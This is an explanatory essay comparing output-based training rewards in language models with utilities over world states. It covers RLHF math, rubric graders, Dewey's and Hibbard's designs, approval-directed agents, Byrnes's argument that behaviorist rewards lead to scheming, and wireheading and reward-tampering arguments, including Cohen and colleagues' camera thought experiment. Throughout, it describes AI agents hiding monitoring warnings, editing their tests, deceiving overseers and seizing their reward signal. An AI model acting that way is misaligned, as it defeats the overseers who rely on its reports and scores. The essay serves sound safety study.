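# Rewards over model outputs and utilities over world states

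## Utility functions, rewards and learned reward models

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. Early writing on AI safety usually pictured an advanced AI as an agent with such a function, which has a goal about the state of the world and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. Developers of today's language models instead train a neural network to continue text, sample answers from it, score them, and adjust the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score applies to a piece of text, or to the record of a session in which the model ran programs and used tools. It may come from a person, a second neural network, or a few lines of code.

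The older picture led to four well-known analyses of how a goal can diverge from the signal used to represent it. In wireheading, an agent seizes control of its reward signal. A delusion box is an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In reward tampering, an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent abandons the model of the world in which its designers stated its goal. These analyses mostly concern idealised agents, and how far they apply to language models depends on training details that were outside the scope of the older papers.

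The older picture is based on expected utility theory. If an action leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to one worth 0, its expected utility is 3, so it is better than a guaranteed outcome worth 2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

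### States, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current situation, in this case the room's temperature. The *action* is switching the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number for each step, higher when the room is near the target. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state. At first the thermostat's policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, it settles on switching the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

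Strictly speaking, the thermostat receives an *observation*, the reading on its thermometer. If the reading always equals the temperature of the room, and nothing else matters to the task, the thermostat observes the state fully. If the thermometer hangs directly above the heater, it may show 72 while the far end of the room is at 63, and it would also show 72 if the whole room were warm. Observation is then partial, and one reading is not enough to choose the right action. The *history*, the sequence of observations and actions so far, helps. For example, a jump from 62 to 72 within a minute of switching on the heater suggests hot air at the sensor. A good policy under partial observation therefore takes the history as its input.

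Reinforcement learning usually aims at the total reward over many steps, with later rewards counting for less:

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards may accept a poor reward now for better ones later, which is why planning comes up so readily in the older arguments.

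Many of those arguments use the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter first described in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action, then receives an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, which might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI is not told what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over its remaining lifetime, averaged across all those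 programs. No computer can carry this out, and *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats AIXI as a theoretical ceiling on machine intelligence from which nobody has yet derived practical algorithms that scale. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) writes each of AIXI's inputs as a pair, an observation and a reward, and defines the utility of a history as the latest reward in it. AIXI has no separate access to whatever its designers wanted the reward to measure.

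### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a reward for a good poem or a clear explanation the way a designer can for a thermostat. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this problem by learning the reward from human judgments. People compare answers, a neural network learns to predict the comparisons, and its predictions serve as the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe in 2022. Developers first take a model that can only continue text and train it on about ten thousand example answers so that it responds to questions. The resulting model is the starting point, or reference model, for the remaining steps.

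A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, so sampling repeatedly from the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt x.

**Collecting comparisons.** An annotator reads the answers side by side and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". Answer A describes how molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while answer B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff", so the annotator picks A. Comparisons are popular because judging answers is easier than writing them. Some interfaces also record how much better the preferred answer is (annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but most developers train only on which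 answer was preferred. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. In many later projects, an AI model compares the answers instead of a human annotator.

**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and answer y. To connect the numbers to the comparisons, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each item a positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, divide through by A's strength, and the result is

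P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose the reward model scores the scattering answer (A) at 2.0 and the vague one (B) at 0.5. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, its exponential is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.22, or 82 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.20, and a training step pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator picked B, which had a predicted probability of 18 percent, the loss is 1.70, and the step pushes the scores in the opposite direction about four and a half times as strongly.

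The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any prediction. The comparisons therefore do not show whether a situation where a user asks about the sky is better than one where a user asks for a poem. A utility function over states of the world would have to rank those situations, while a reward model fitted in this way only ranks the answers within each situation.

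**Training the policy.** The language model now becomes the policy. It answers a fresh batch of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to raise

the average of r(x,y) − β × (drift from the starting model).

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single answer, it reduces to the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become. Suppose the starting model would produce an answer once in a thousand draws and the new policy produces it once in ten. The natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, which is much smaller than the gain from an answer that scores 1.5 higher than the alternative. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, which is larger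 than that gain. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point tends to produce answers that score well without being ones people would judge to be good.

Lambert points out that this set-up leaves out much of ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, and an answer does not influence which prompt comes next. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, the whole answer gets one score, and there is usually no discounting because there are no later steps. Developers also choose and retrain the reward, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is a fixed part of the environment. Multi-turn training, where a model acts many times before receiving a score, restores some of the missing structure.

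The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the usual justification for representing preferences as a single number, but Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that almost none of its conditions hold for annotators' preferences. These preferences drift while annotators work and shift with the way an interface frames the choice. They can also be cyclic when the options are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula will still fit scores to such data. The scores are useful for predicting choices, but they should not be read as a measurement of something the annotators consistently want.

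### Automatic checks and written rubrics

RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers use it instead of a reward model, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes it as the same loop as RLHF with a different reward, r. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of reward in a set-up built on a collection of 93,244 tasks from the chip company NVIDIA. A symbolic checker compares mathematical answers, and a program written by the model must pass all its tests, of which there are up to 50. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails or the checker cannot process it.

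For questions that have no test suite, such as requests for medical advice, developers use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a particular prompt. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In *RubricArmor* (2026) the reward is the share of criteria met, so four out of five gives 0.8. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. It adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the highest possible total. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely cause of a symptom, 3 for advising when to see a doctor, and −4 for recommending a dose without asking about allergies. An answer that names the cause and recommends a dose without asking about allergies, but doesn't say when to see a doctor, gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

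The judge can be wrong about any of these criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats every judge as an imperfect approximation of an unattainable ideal, and argues that training tolerates a good deal of error in the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it, and that a rubric can be at fault even when the judge applies it correctly. The two positions are compatible if most errors are scattered, with no pattern for the policy to learn.

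Several graders score a large model during training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, lists the following graders.

| Task | Grader | What becomes the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code, logic, following instructions | Rule-based program | Result of the check |
| Science and mathematics | AI model that verifies the answer | The verifier's verdict |
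| Open-ended requests | AI model that compares the answer with a fixed reference answer | Its confidence, converted to a Bradley–Terry win rate |
| Web search | Language model | Match between the entities found and those expected |
| Research reports | Language model with a rubric | Judgements on each criterion, reduced to pass or fail |

StepFun added safeguards against some flaws in these graders. The comparison model lowers its confidence in long answers, because answers otherwise get longer during training. An answer with invented citations scores zero, whatever its other merits. While the comparison model is being trained, another model checks its reasoning and reduces its reward when it reaches the right preference through faulty logic.

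Practice also varies on the drift penalty, which was central to RLHF in 2022 but is very weak or absent in some current recipes. StepFun applied one with a coefficient of 0.001, and only in the final stage. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports runs on an NVIDIA model with no such penalty; training on expert-written software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9 to 92.1 percent.

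AIXI receives its reward as an input and plans how to get more of it. In the basic RLHF set-up, a language model writes an answer, and training uses the score to update the model's parameters, but the score never appears in the model's input. This difference is probably large for a single answer to a single question. It is less clear that it is large for a model that works for hours with tools, perhaps on the same machine as the tests that will grade it. Which of the older arguments still hold when the reward scores an output?

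## What is being scored: world states, observations, beliefs or outputs

Suppose a company's nightly backup job has broken and its monitoring page shows a warning. An administrator asks a language model for a script that fixes the problem. Answer A repairs the job 90 percent of the time. Whether or not the repair works, it leaves the warning on the page, so a person has to check the job and clear the warning. Answer B repairs the job 40 percent of the time and always hides the warning. Anyone who knew these figures would pick A, but a scoring function may not rank A higher, depending on what it takes as input.

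| What receives the score | Function | Version used in the example | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | U(s) | 1 if the job works, 0 if not, averaged over outcomes | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| History of observations and actions | u(h) | 1 if the page shows no warning at the end, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent's model of the world | u(h,z), averaged over z | Probability that the job works, according to the agent's model | 0.90 (0.32 if the model is faulty) | 0.40 (0.93 if the model is faulty) |
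| Output | r(x,y) | An accurate forecast of whether the job will work | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Internal activity | r(x,y,a) | The language model's expected surprise at the result, in bits | 0.47 | 0.97 |

### World states

A world-state utility U(s) depends on the full state of the world, s, whether or not anyone observes it. If the job fails silently and everyone at the company believes it works, U is still 0. The expected utility is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B.

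This version of U does not depend on the warning, although a company that does not know its backups are broken may lose its data. The designers could instead give 1 to a working job, 0 to a broken job that someone notices in time, and −5 to a broken job that nobody notices. If a visible warning always leads someone to notice and a hidden one never does, A still gets 0.9, while B gets 0.4 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.6. Hiding the warning lowers B's expected utility because it leaves the broken job unnoticed, which this U penalizes without mentioning warnings.

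A ranking of final states can leave out things that people care about. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, gives the example of wanting humans to remain in control. If only the final state counts, an AI could disempower people now and hand power back much later. Applying the utility to the whole sequence of world states fixes this, but it weakens Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known 2017 argument that an agent with preferences about future states should act like a utility maximiser, because otherwise it wastes resources by its own standards. For example, a diner who pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, and another cent to swap back, is losing money for nothing. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that if preferences can range over entire histories of the universe, any behaviour is optimal for some set of preferences. Byrnes suggests that the diner may not care about pizza and may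 instead enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if the agent cares about outcomes, and it is an open question whether a model trained on scores for its answers does.

No program can compute U(s) directly, because no program receives the world state s as an input. Everitt and Hutter (2016) therefore separate the utility function from the reward signal in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses the rewards it receives as evidence about a utility function it must learn.

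### Histories of observations and actions

In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain that by an advanced AI's goal system they mean a future design with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs". They distinguish this from a reinforcement learner, whose only goal is to maximise expected reward and which may hijack its own reward function. The formal work of the time mostly did not put utilities on world states, and neither did the two researchers they cite for this design: Dewey put them on histories, and Hibbard on a model that the agent learns.

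Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) writes the utility function as u: H → [0,1], where H is the set of possible histories of observations and actions. For the paper's reinforcement-learning agent, u(h) is the latest reward. Its goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The paper computes this utility from the observations alone, as g(o₁, …, oₙ), although it sounds closer to a goal about the world. The paper also defines an agent that tries to predict its next observation and one that tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

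A technical reason for defining utility over histories is that AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are arbitrary programs. One program might contain something that corresponds to a disk or a backup job, while another makes the same predictions with quite different internal machinery. The programs share only their inputs and outputs, which are the agent's actions and observations. A designer who must write the utility function before the agent has learned anything can therefore refer to little besides those actions and observations.

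In the backup example, a function that gives 1 for a clear monitoring page prefers B. A history also records what the agent did, so the designers could also require that no command in the history has hidden a warning. Both answers then get 0, which removes the incentive to hide the warning but gives no credit for repairing the job. A better u(h) could return the probability that the job is running given the whole history, which is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. Utilities over histories can therefore be good or bad guides to the world, and those that depend only on observations are the most open to deception.

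The history-based form is still in use. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to a wider class of utilities over histories. This raises the question of what value to assign when a hypothesis predicts only the first part of a history, which some authors interpret as a chance that the agent dies.

### Dewey's alternatives to reward maximisation

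Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered three designs. Write P(h|a) for the probability that the agent's complete history will be h if it takes action a now. Each agent takes the action with the highest value of one of these sums over possible histories:

- Reward maximiser: Σₕ P(h|a) × (total reward in h)
- Observation-utility maximiser: Σₕ P(h|a) × U(h)
- Value learner: Σₕ P(h|a) × Σ_U P(U|h) × U(h)

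Total reward is a function of the history, so formally a reward maximiser is a kind of observation-utility maximiser. But unlike other observation-utility maximisers, it receives its rewards from outside as part of its input, which gives it a reason to take control of whatever sends them. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that such agents would often work at cross-purposes with people, whose goals are different.

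An observation-utility maximiser judges plans with the utility function it currently has, U. If it considers replacing U with a function that always returns 1, it rejects the plan, because the resulting futures are no better according to U, and probably worse. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes this as getting around the "easy problem of wireheading". The design doesn't fix a badly chosen U. If U gives 1 whenever the monitoring page shows no warning, a plan to hide the warning still scores 1.

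Value learners are for cases where the designers cannot write down the utility function in advance. The designers supply a list of candidate functions and a rule, P(U|h), that gives the probability that each candidate U is right given a history h. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two locations are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and asking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scored its options with the current even mixture of the two utility functions, either destination would be worth 0.5 whether or not it asked, so asking would only lower its score by 0.1. A value learner instead scores each possible future using the probabilities that future's history would support. Asking would reveal which function is right and let the drone deliver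 accordingly, so asking has an expected value of 0.9 and the drone asks.

For any given history, the inner sum Σ_U P(U|h) × U(h) is a number, so the value learner has a single fixed utility over histories. The difficulty then lies entirely in choosing P(U|h), the rule for how a history counts as evidence for each utility function. If the evidence is what people say they want, and the agent can influence what they say, then influencing them may increase its expected utility. The blog post proposes testing for this by asking whether the agent would assign positive expected utility to pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

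Reward models in RLHF have a similar job to P(U|h), since they turn human judgments into a guide to what is valuable. In the basic set-up, though, developers decide which comparisons to collect and fit the reward model to them. The policy does not choose what evidence about values to gather, so it doesn't have the value learner's reason to ask questions or its opportunity to bias the answers.

### The agent's own model of the world

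Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, put an extra step between the history and the score. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history, with shorter programs favoured. The internal states of q, written z, stand for things the agent cannot see, such as whether a disk is healthy. The agent then computes its utility from these states and averages over the ones that are consistent with what it has seen:

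u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Hibbard explains the idea with his own dogs. He cannot see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he cannot hear them, he believes they are resting and reasonably happy. He bases that evaluation on a mental model of the dogs built from past observations. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, so it does not change his evaluation of how they are doing. An agent built on this principle would want accurate information about whatever it values. Hibbard proved, under some assumptions, that such an agent would not choose to modify its utility function.

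Because u(h) still depends only on the history, Hibbard can use it in the same equations as Ring and Orseau. It is belief-based because an observation affects the score only through the agent's model. This helps a great deal if the model is accurate. In the backup example, an accurate model predicts that, whatever happens to the job, A leaves the warning up and B hides it. The page then carries no information about the job, so A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.4.

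Now suppose the model treats the page as reliable, with a warning for 95 percent of broken jobs and 5 percent of working ones. After A the warning is visible, and Bayes' theorem lowers the probability that the job works to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

After B the page is clear, and the probability rises to

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.93.

The faulty model reverses the ranking, even though the utility function is exactly what the designers wanted.

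Designers also have to connect "the backup job works" to something inside a model that does not exist yet when they write the utility function. Hibbard suggests specifications, such as text descriptions and images, that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. (Peter de Blanc had examined a related problem in 2011, that of an agent which replaces its model after the designers have stated the goal.)

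Another option is to teach the goal with labelled examples. Demski imagines people showing a system many situations, some of which involve building a bridge, and training a classifier on the corresponding states of its world model. The classifier could learn to recognise bridge-building, or it could learn to recognise situations that these people labelled as bridge-building. The second hypothesis fits the labels at least as well, and better wherever someone made a mistake. More examples of the same kind would not help, because every new label would also fit the second hypothesis. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds that contain no labellers, which would require the system to explain its model in terms people can understand. The comparisons used in RLHF have the same ambiguity, since they cannot by themselves distinguish good answers from answers that annotators mark as good.

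### The ideal output reward

A reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x, neither of which is a state of the world. But answers affect the world, and a designer who cares about those effects can ask what score for an answer would properly reflect them.

Let D(x) be the frequency of each prompt, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. Let P(s | x, do(y)) be the probability that the world ends up in state s if someone gives that answer. The expected utility of using the policy is then

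J(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σ_y π(y|x) Σₛ P(s | x, do(y)) U(s).

The policy does not appear in the innermost sum, which depends only on the prompt and the answer. Give that sum a name:

r*(x,y) = E[U(s) | x, do(y)].

J(π) is now the average of r*(x,y) over the policy's answers. If the reward is r*, a policy that maximises average output reward therefore maximises expected world-state utility. For the backup request, r* is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. With the extra penalty for unnoticed failures, A stays at 0.9 and B falls to −2.6.

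The notation do(y), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone made y happen. The distinction matters because answers in existing records are correlated with circumstances that the prompt may leave out. Technicians mostly advise restoring from an old tape when everything else has failed, so in the records that advice often comes before a bad outcome. A grader who learned from this correlation would give the advice a lower score. The ideal reward depends instead on what would happen if the model gave the advice in response to this prompt.

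The derivation also shows that a reward model can identify the best policy even if it only ranks answers to the same prompt. Such rankings leave a constant c(x) undetermined for each prompt, but adding these constants to the reward changes J by Σₓ D(x)c(x), which is the same for every policy. This holds only if answers do not affect which prompts arrive. Otherwise, a model could increase its reward by steering a conversation towards prompts with high constants. The derivation also treats each answer separately, although a deployed model may give the same advice to a million people, with a combined effect that differs from the sum of the individual effects.

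The drawback of scoring outputs is that the grader has to predict their consequences. In the example, it has to predict that B's script will usually fail, perhaps by reading the code. Its scores do not have to be exact. The ideal scores are 0.5 apart, so errors smaller than 0.25 on each answer cannot reverse the order. Small errors matter more when a policy has thousands of possible answers to explore, because the highest-scoring answer is then likely to be one that the grader has overrated.

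The developers could instead run the script for a week and score the result. If they test the backups by restoring files from them, each run scores 1 or 0, and the average over many runs equals r*. If they rely on the monitoring page, B gets full marks every time. Waiting a week lets the developers measure the result instead of forecasting it, but the answer being scored may affect the measurement.

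Scoring in advance has an advantage here, because nothing that happens afterwards can change the reward. Suppose B's script also emails the administrator a week later to ask for a five-star rating. If the rating is the reward, a persuasive email raises it. If the grader has already scored the script, the email cannot change the score, and a grader who read the code may well have marked the script down for including it. The policy still has a reason to give answers with good long-term effects, but the score reflects only the effects the grader expected, not unexpected benefits or harms. Google DeepMind's MONA training method builds on this property.

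### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in 2014, before RLHF became standard for language models. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the overseer rates actions by their expected consequences, the ratings are estimates of r*. A policy trained with RLHF, by contrast, need not predict any ratings when it answers, because training has already made highly rated answers more likely.

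The agent's choice can depend on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. But if a safe crossing is worth 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected utility of about −9, and the detour is far better.

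The bridge example also applies to RLHF when training uses only which answer annotators preferred. If annotators knew how each crossing had turned out, they would prefer crossing in 99 of 100 cases, and a Bradley–Terry model would score it about 4.6 points above the detour. If they judged the decision on what was known beforehand, they would choose the detour. It is therefore important that annotators judge the risk in the answer rather than simply reward whatever turned out best.

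Demski compares approval-directed agents with Dewey's observation-utility maximisers, and *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) develops the comparison. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function will edit the function, and Dewey's design prevents this by judging plans with the current function. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's eventual approval may deceive or brainwash that person. With an approval-directed agent, the person as they are now judges the plan, and people generally disapprove of plans to brainwash them.

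The main objection is that judging actions one at a time makes agents less capable. Demski asks how approval-directed agents could compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes imagines an AI that, while trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology, considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what these are, so neither the overseer nor an accurate imitation of the overseer can judge whether the plan is good. *Value learners & wireheading* makes a similar point about greedy agents, which take whichever action scores best right now. All of their intelligence has to be in the score, whereas successful Go programs also look several moves ahead.

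In response, Christiano proposed improving the overseer along with the agent, so that at each stage the overseer only needs to be slightly smarter than the agent. Byrnes does not think the proposed methods for doing this would work well. Their disagreement matters less for tasks whose outputs can be checked without predicting consequences. A proof checker, for example, can verify an argument it could never have found. A ten-year business plan has no such checker, and a grader who cannot foresee how the plan will turn out may reward whatever sounds sensible. I expect the loss of capability to be greatest for tasks like this.

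### Scores on internal activity

In *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions or on the state of the world. World-state utilities and output rewards both fit this definition, including the reward model in RLHF, whose only input is text. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what happens inside the system. For a language model, it could be written r(x,y,a), where a is the network's activations while it produces y. Written reasoning that the grader reads is part of the output y, so scoring it does not make a reward non-behaviorist.

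Curiosity rewards are the best-known example in machine learning. They are higher when a system encounters something it failed to predict, so they depend on its predictions as well as on what happened. Suppose the language model in the backup example predicts using both scripts' true success rates and later receives a report of whether the job ran. Its expected surprise, measured as entropy, is 0.47 bits for A and 0.97 bits for B, because B works 40 percent of the time and its result is much less predictable. A curiosity reward would therefore favour B. Access to a system's internals does not make a reward safe, and Byrnes himself thinks that curiosity makes alignment harder.

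Byrnes is interested in rewards that resemble human social instincts. Someone who takes pride in being honest may feel bad about planning a deception that nobody would discover, because the thought itself is unpleasant. Behaviorist rewards cannot make a thought unpleasant in this way. Byrnes argues that because no grader catches every case, a penalty for lying and stealing is the same in training as a penalty for getting caught. He therefore expects the system to learn to follow the rules unless it can get away with breaking them. Setting traps would not solve the problem. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes has learned which attempts fail, and will probably still leave if a riot opens the front gate.

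Byrnes concedes that the argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning does not generally find the highest-scoring policy. He also accepts that RLHF has not produced models that plot to escape. He thinks this is because language models get most of their abilities from earlier training on text, and because RLHF gives them little reward for long-term schemes. He is more worried about heavy training on automatically checked tasks, which has already produced models that lie and cheat.

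The argument depends on what the reward function misses. A score based on the true state of the world would be behaviorist by Byrnes's definition, but it would count a theft whether or not anyone noticed it. Developers cannot build that score, so they might add a detector that reads the network's activations and subtracts points when it finds signs of intent to conceal something. In the backup example, a working detector would lower B's score even if the grader overlooked the line of code that hides the warning. But the detector would also become part of the grader, so training could favour activations that it misclassifies.

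## Wireheading: seizing the reward signal

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University, reported that rats would work to stimulate their own brains. They had implanted an electrode in each rat's brain and wired it to a lever that delivered a brief current when pressed. Some rats with electrodes in the septal area pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and they lost interest after the experimenters switched off the current. In later experiments by other researchers, some hungry rats kept pressing for stimulation instead of food.

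In an ordinary rat's life, signals in these regions accompany things that help it survive, such as eating. The lever produced the signal without the food. Writers on AI use the word *wireheading* for similar behaviour in a machine that acts on its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to reward. The argument that an AI would do this has four premises:

1. The score comes from a physical process, and the agent's actions can change that process.
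2. The agent pursues the score itself, and not just the things its designers wanted the score to track.
3. The agent can find an intervention on the process and carry it out.
4. The intervention pays better than the task, even allowing for the risk that it fails or that someone stops it.

An agent that plans well and meets all four conditions will seize its reward signal. Olds and Milner met the first and third conditions themselves by putting a lever in the cage.

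The fourth premise depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the task pays 0.8 per step. Seizing the signal takes 20 steps, which pay nothing. It then pays 1 per step forever with probability 1 − q, and nothing at all with probability q, because someone switches the agent off. With a discount factor γ, the task is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and the seizure is worth γ²⁰(1 − q)/(1 − γ). Seizing the signal is therefore better if

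γ²⁰(1 − q) > 0.8.

At γ = 0.9, the left side is at most 0.12, so the seizure is not worth the wait even if it is certain to succeed. At γ = 0.99, the agent would accept about a 2 percent risk of failure, and at γ = 0.999, about 18 percent. An agent that does better at the task would accept less risk. If it already earns 0.99 per step, it would accept a risk of less than 1 percent, even if the seizure took no time.

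### The premises applied to four systems

| System | 1. Actions can change the scoring process | 2. Pursues the score | 3. Can find and carry out the intervention | 4. Intervention pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI in the real world | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes, if its actions allow one | Yes, over a long enough lifetime |
| Maximiser of world-state utility | Possibly | No | Possibly | No, by its own utility function |
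| Chat model with one score per answer from a frozen reward model | Hardly at all | Uncertain | Very unlikely | No |
| Agent with tools | Depends on its permissions | Uncertain | Often | Depends on monitoring and penalties |

If AIXI acts in the real world, its reward arrives through some sensor, cable or program in that world, and it considers hypotheses in which it can tamper with that channel. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known criticism of the wireheading argument as applied to trained systems, but Turner accepts the argument for AIXI, which "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. Turner objects that real reinforcement learning does not produce AIXI as it improves.

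An agent that maximises utility over world states judges plans by their effects on the world, so a false reading from a meter fixed at the maximum adds no utility. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, where the agent judges possible futures with its current reward function. Such an agent might still seize the reward mechanism for a different reason. Quintin Pope, quoted by Turner, suggests that an AI with its own goals would probably want control of the button that triggers its training, to stop people from changing those goals. Pope classes this as power-seeking. So although the four premises are enough for an agent to seize the signal, an agent could also do so without the second.

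Consider a chat model that is scored once per answer. The reward model runs on the developers' computers with fixed parameters, and the policy can only write text for it to read. An answer that exploits the reward model's errors may score higher than it deserves, but this is reward gaming, because the process that computes the score is intact. To change that process, the text would have to trigger a bug in the training software. The policy would also gain little by doing so, because the episode ends with the answer. Even if it took control of all later scores, it would receive none of them in that episode.

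A programming agent that can run commands and edit the folder containing its tests can change those tests with one command. Developers can restrict the agent's permissions, which affects the first premise, and they can monitor it and penalise tampering, which affects the fourth. The third premise holds for many such set-ups, since current models are good programmers. It is much harder to determine whether the agent would want to change its tests, and most of the disagreement about wireheading is over this question.

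### An agent that investigates where its reward comes from

In a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would come to pursue the reward signal. Cohen explains their reasoning on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always correct. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

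The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. In what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records. If nothing has come between the camera and the box, both models fit all the agent's past data equally well. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera records, even though the designers gave it a perfect measure of how good the world is.

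The argument rests on six assumptions, all about sufficiently advanced agents:

1. They form hypotheses about the source of their reward at least as well as people would.
2. They plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running an experiment when the information is worth its cost.
3. They do not start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell the two apart are cheap.
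5. Their range of actions is rich enough for some course of action to give them lasting control of the reward.
6. They can beat weaker opponents, including people, at any game that they can win.

The first four assumptions lead to the second premise of the wireheading argument, and the last two supply most of the rest of the argument. A rough calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions combine. Suppose the agent assigns the proximal model a probability of 1 percent, a test reduces its total reward by one unit, and, if the proximal model is right, the agent can raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 on every later step. Over T steps, the expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.4 × T, which exceeds the one unit lost once T is above 250. If the agent assigns the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, T must be above 2.5 billion.

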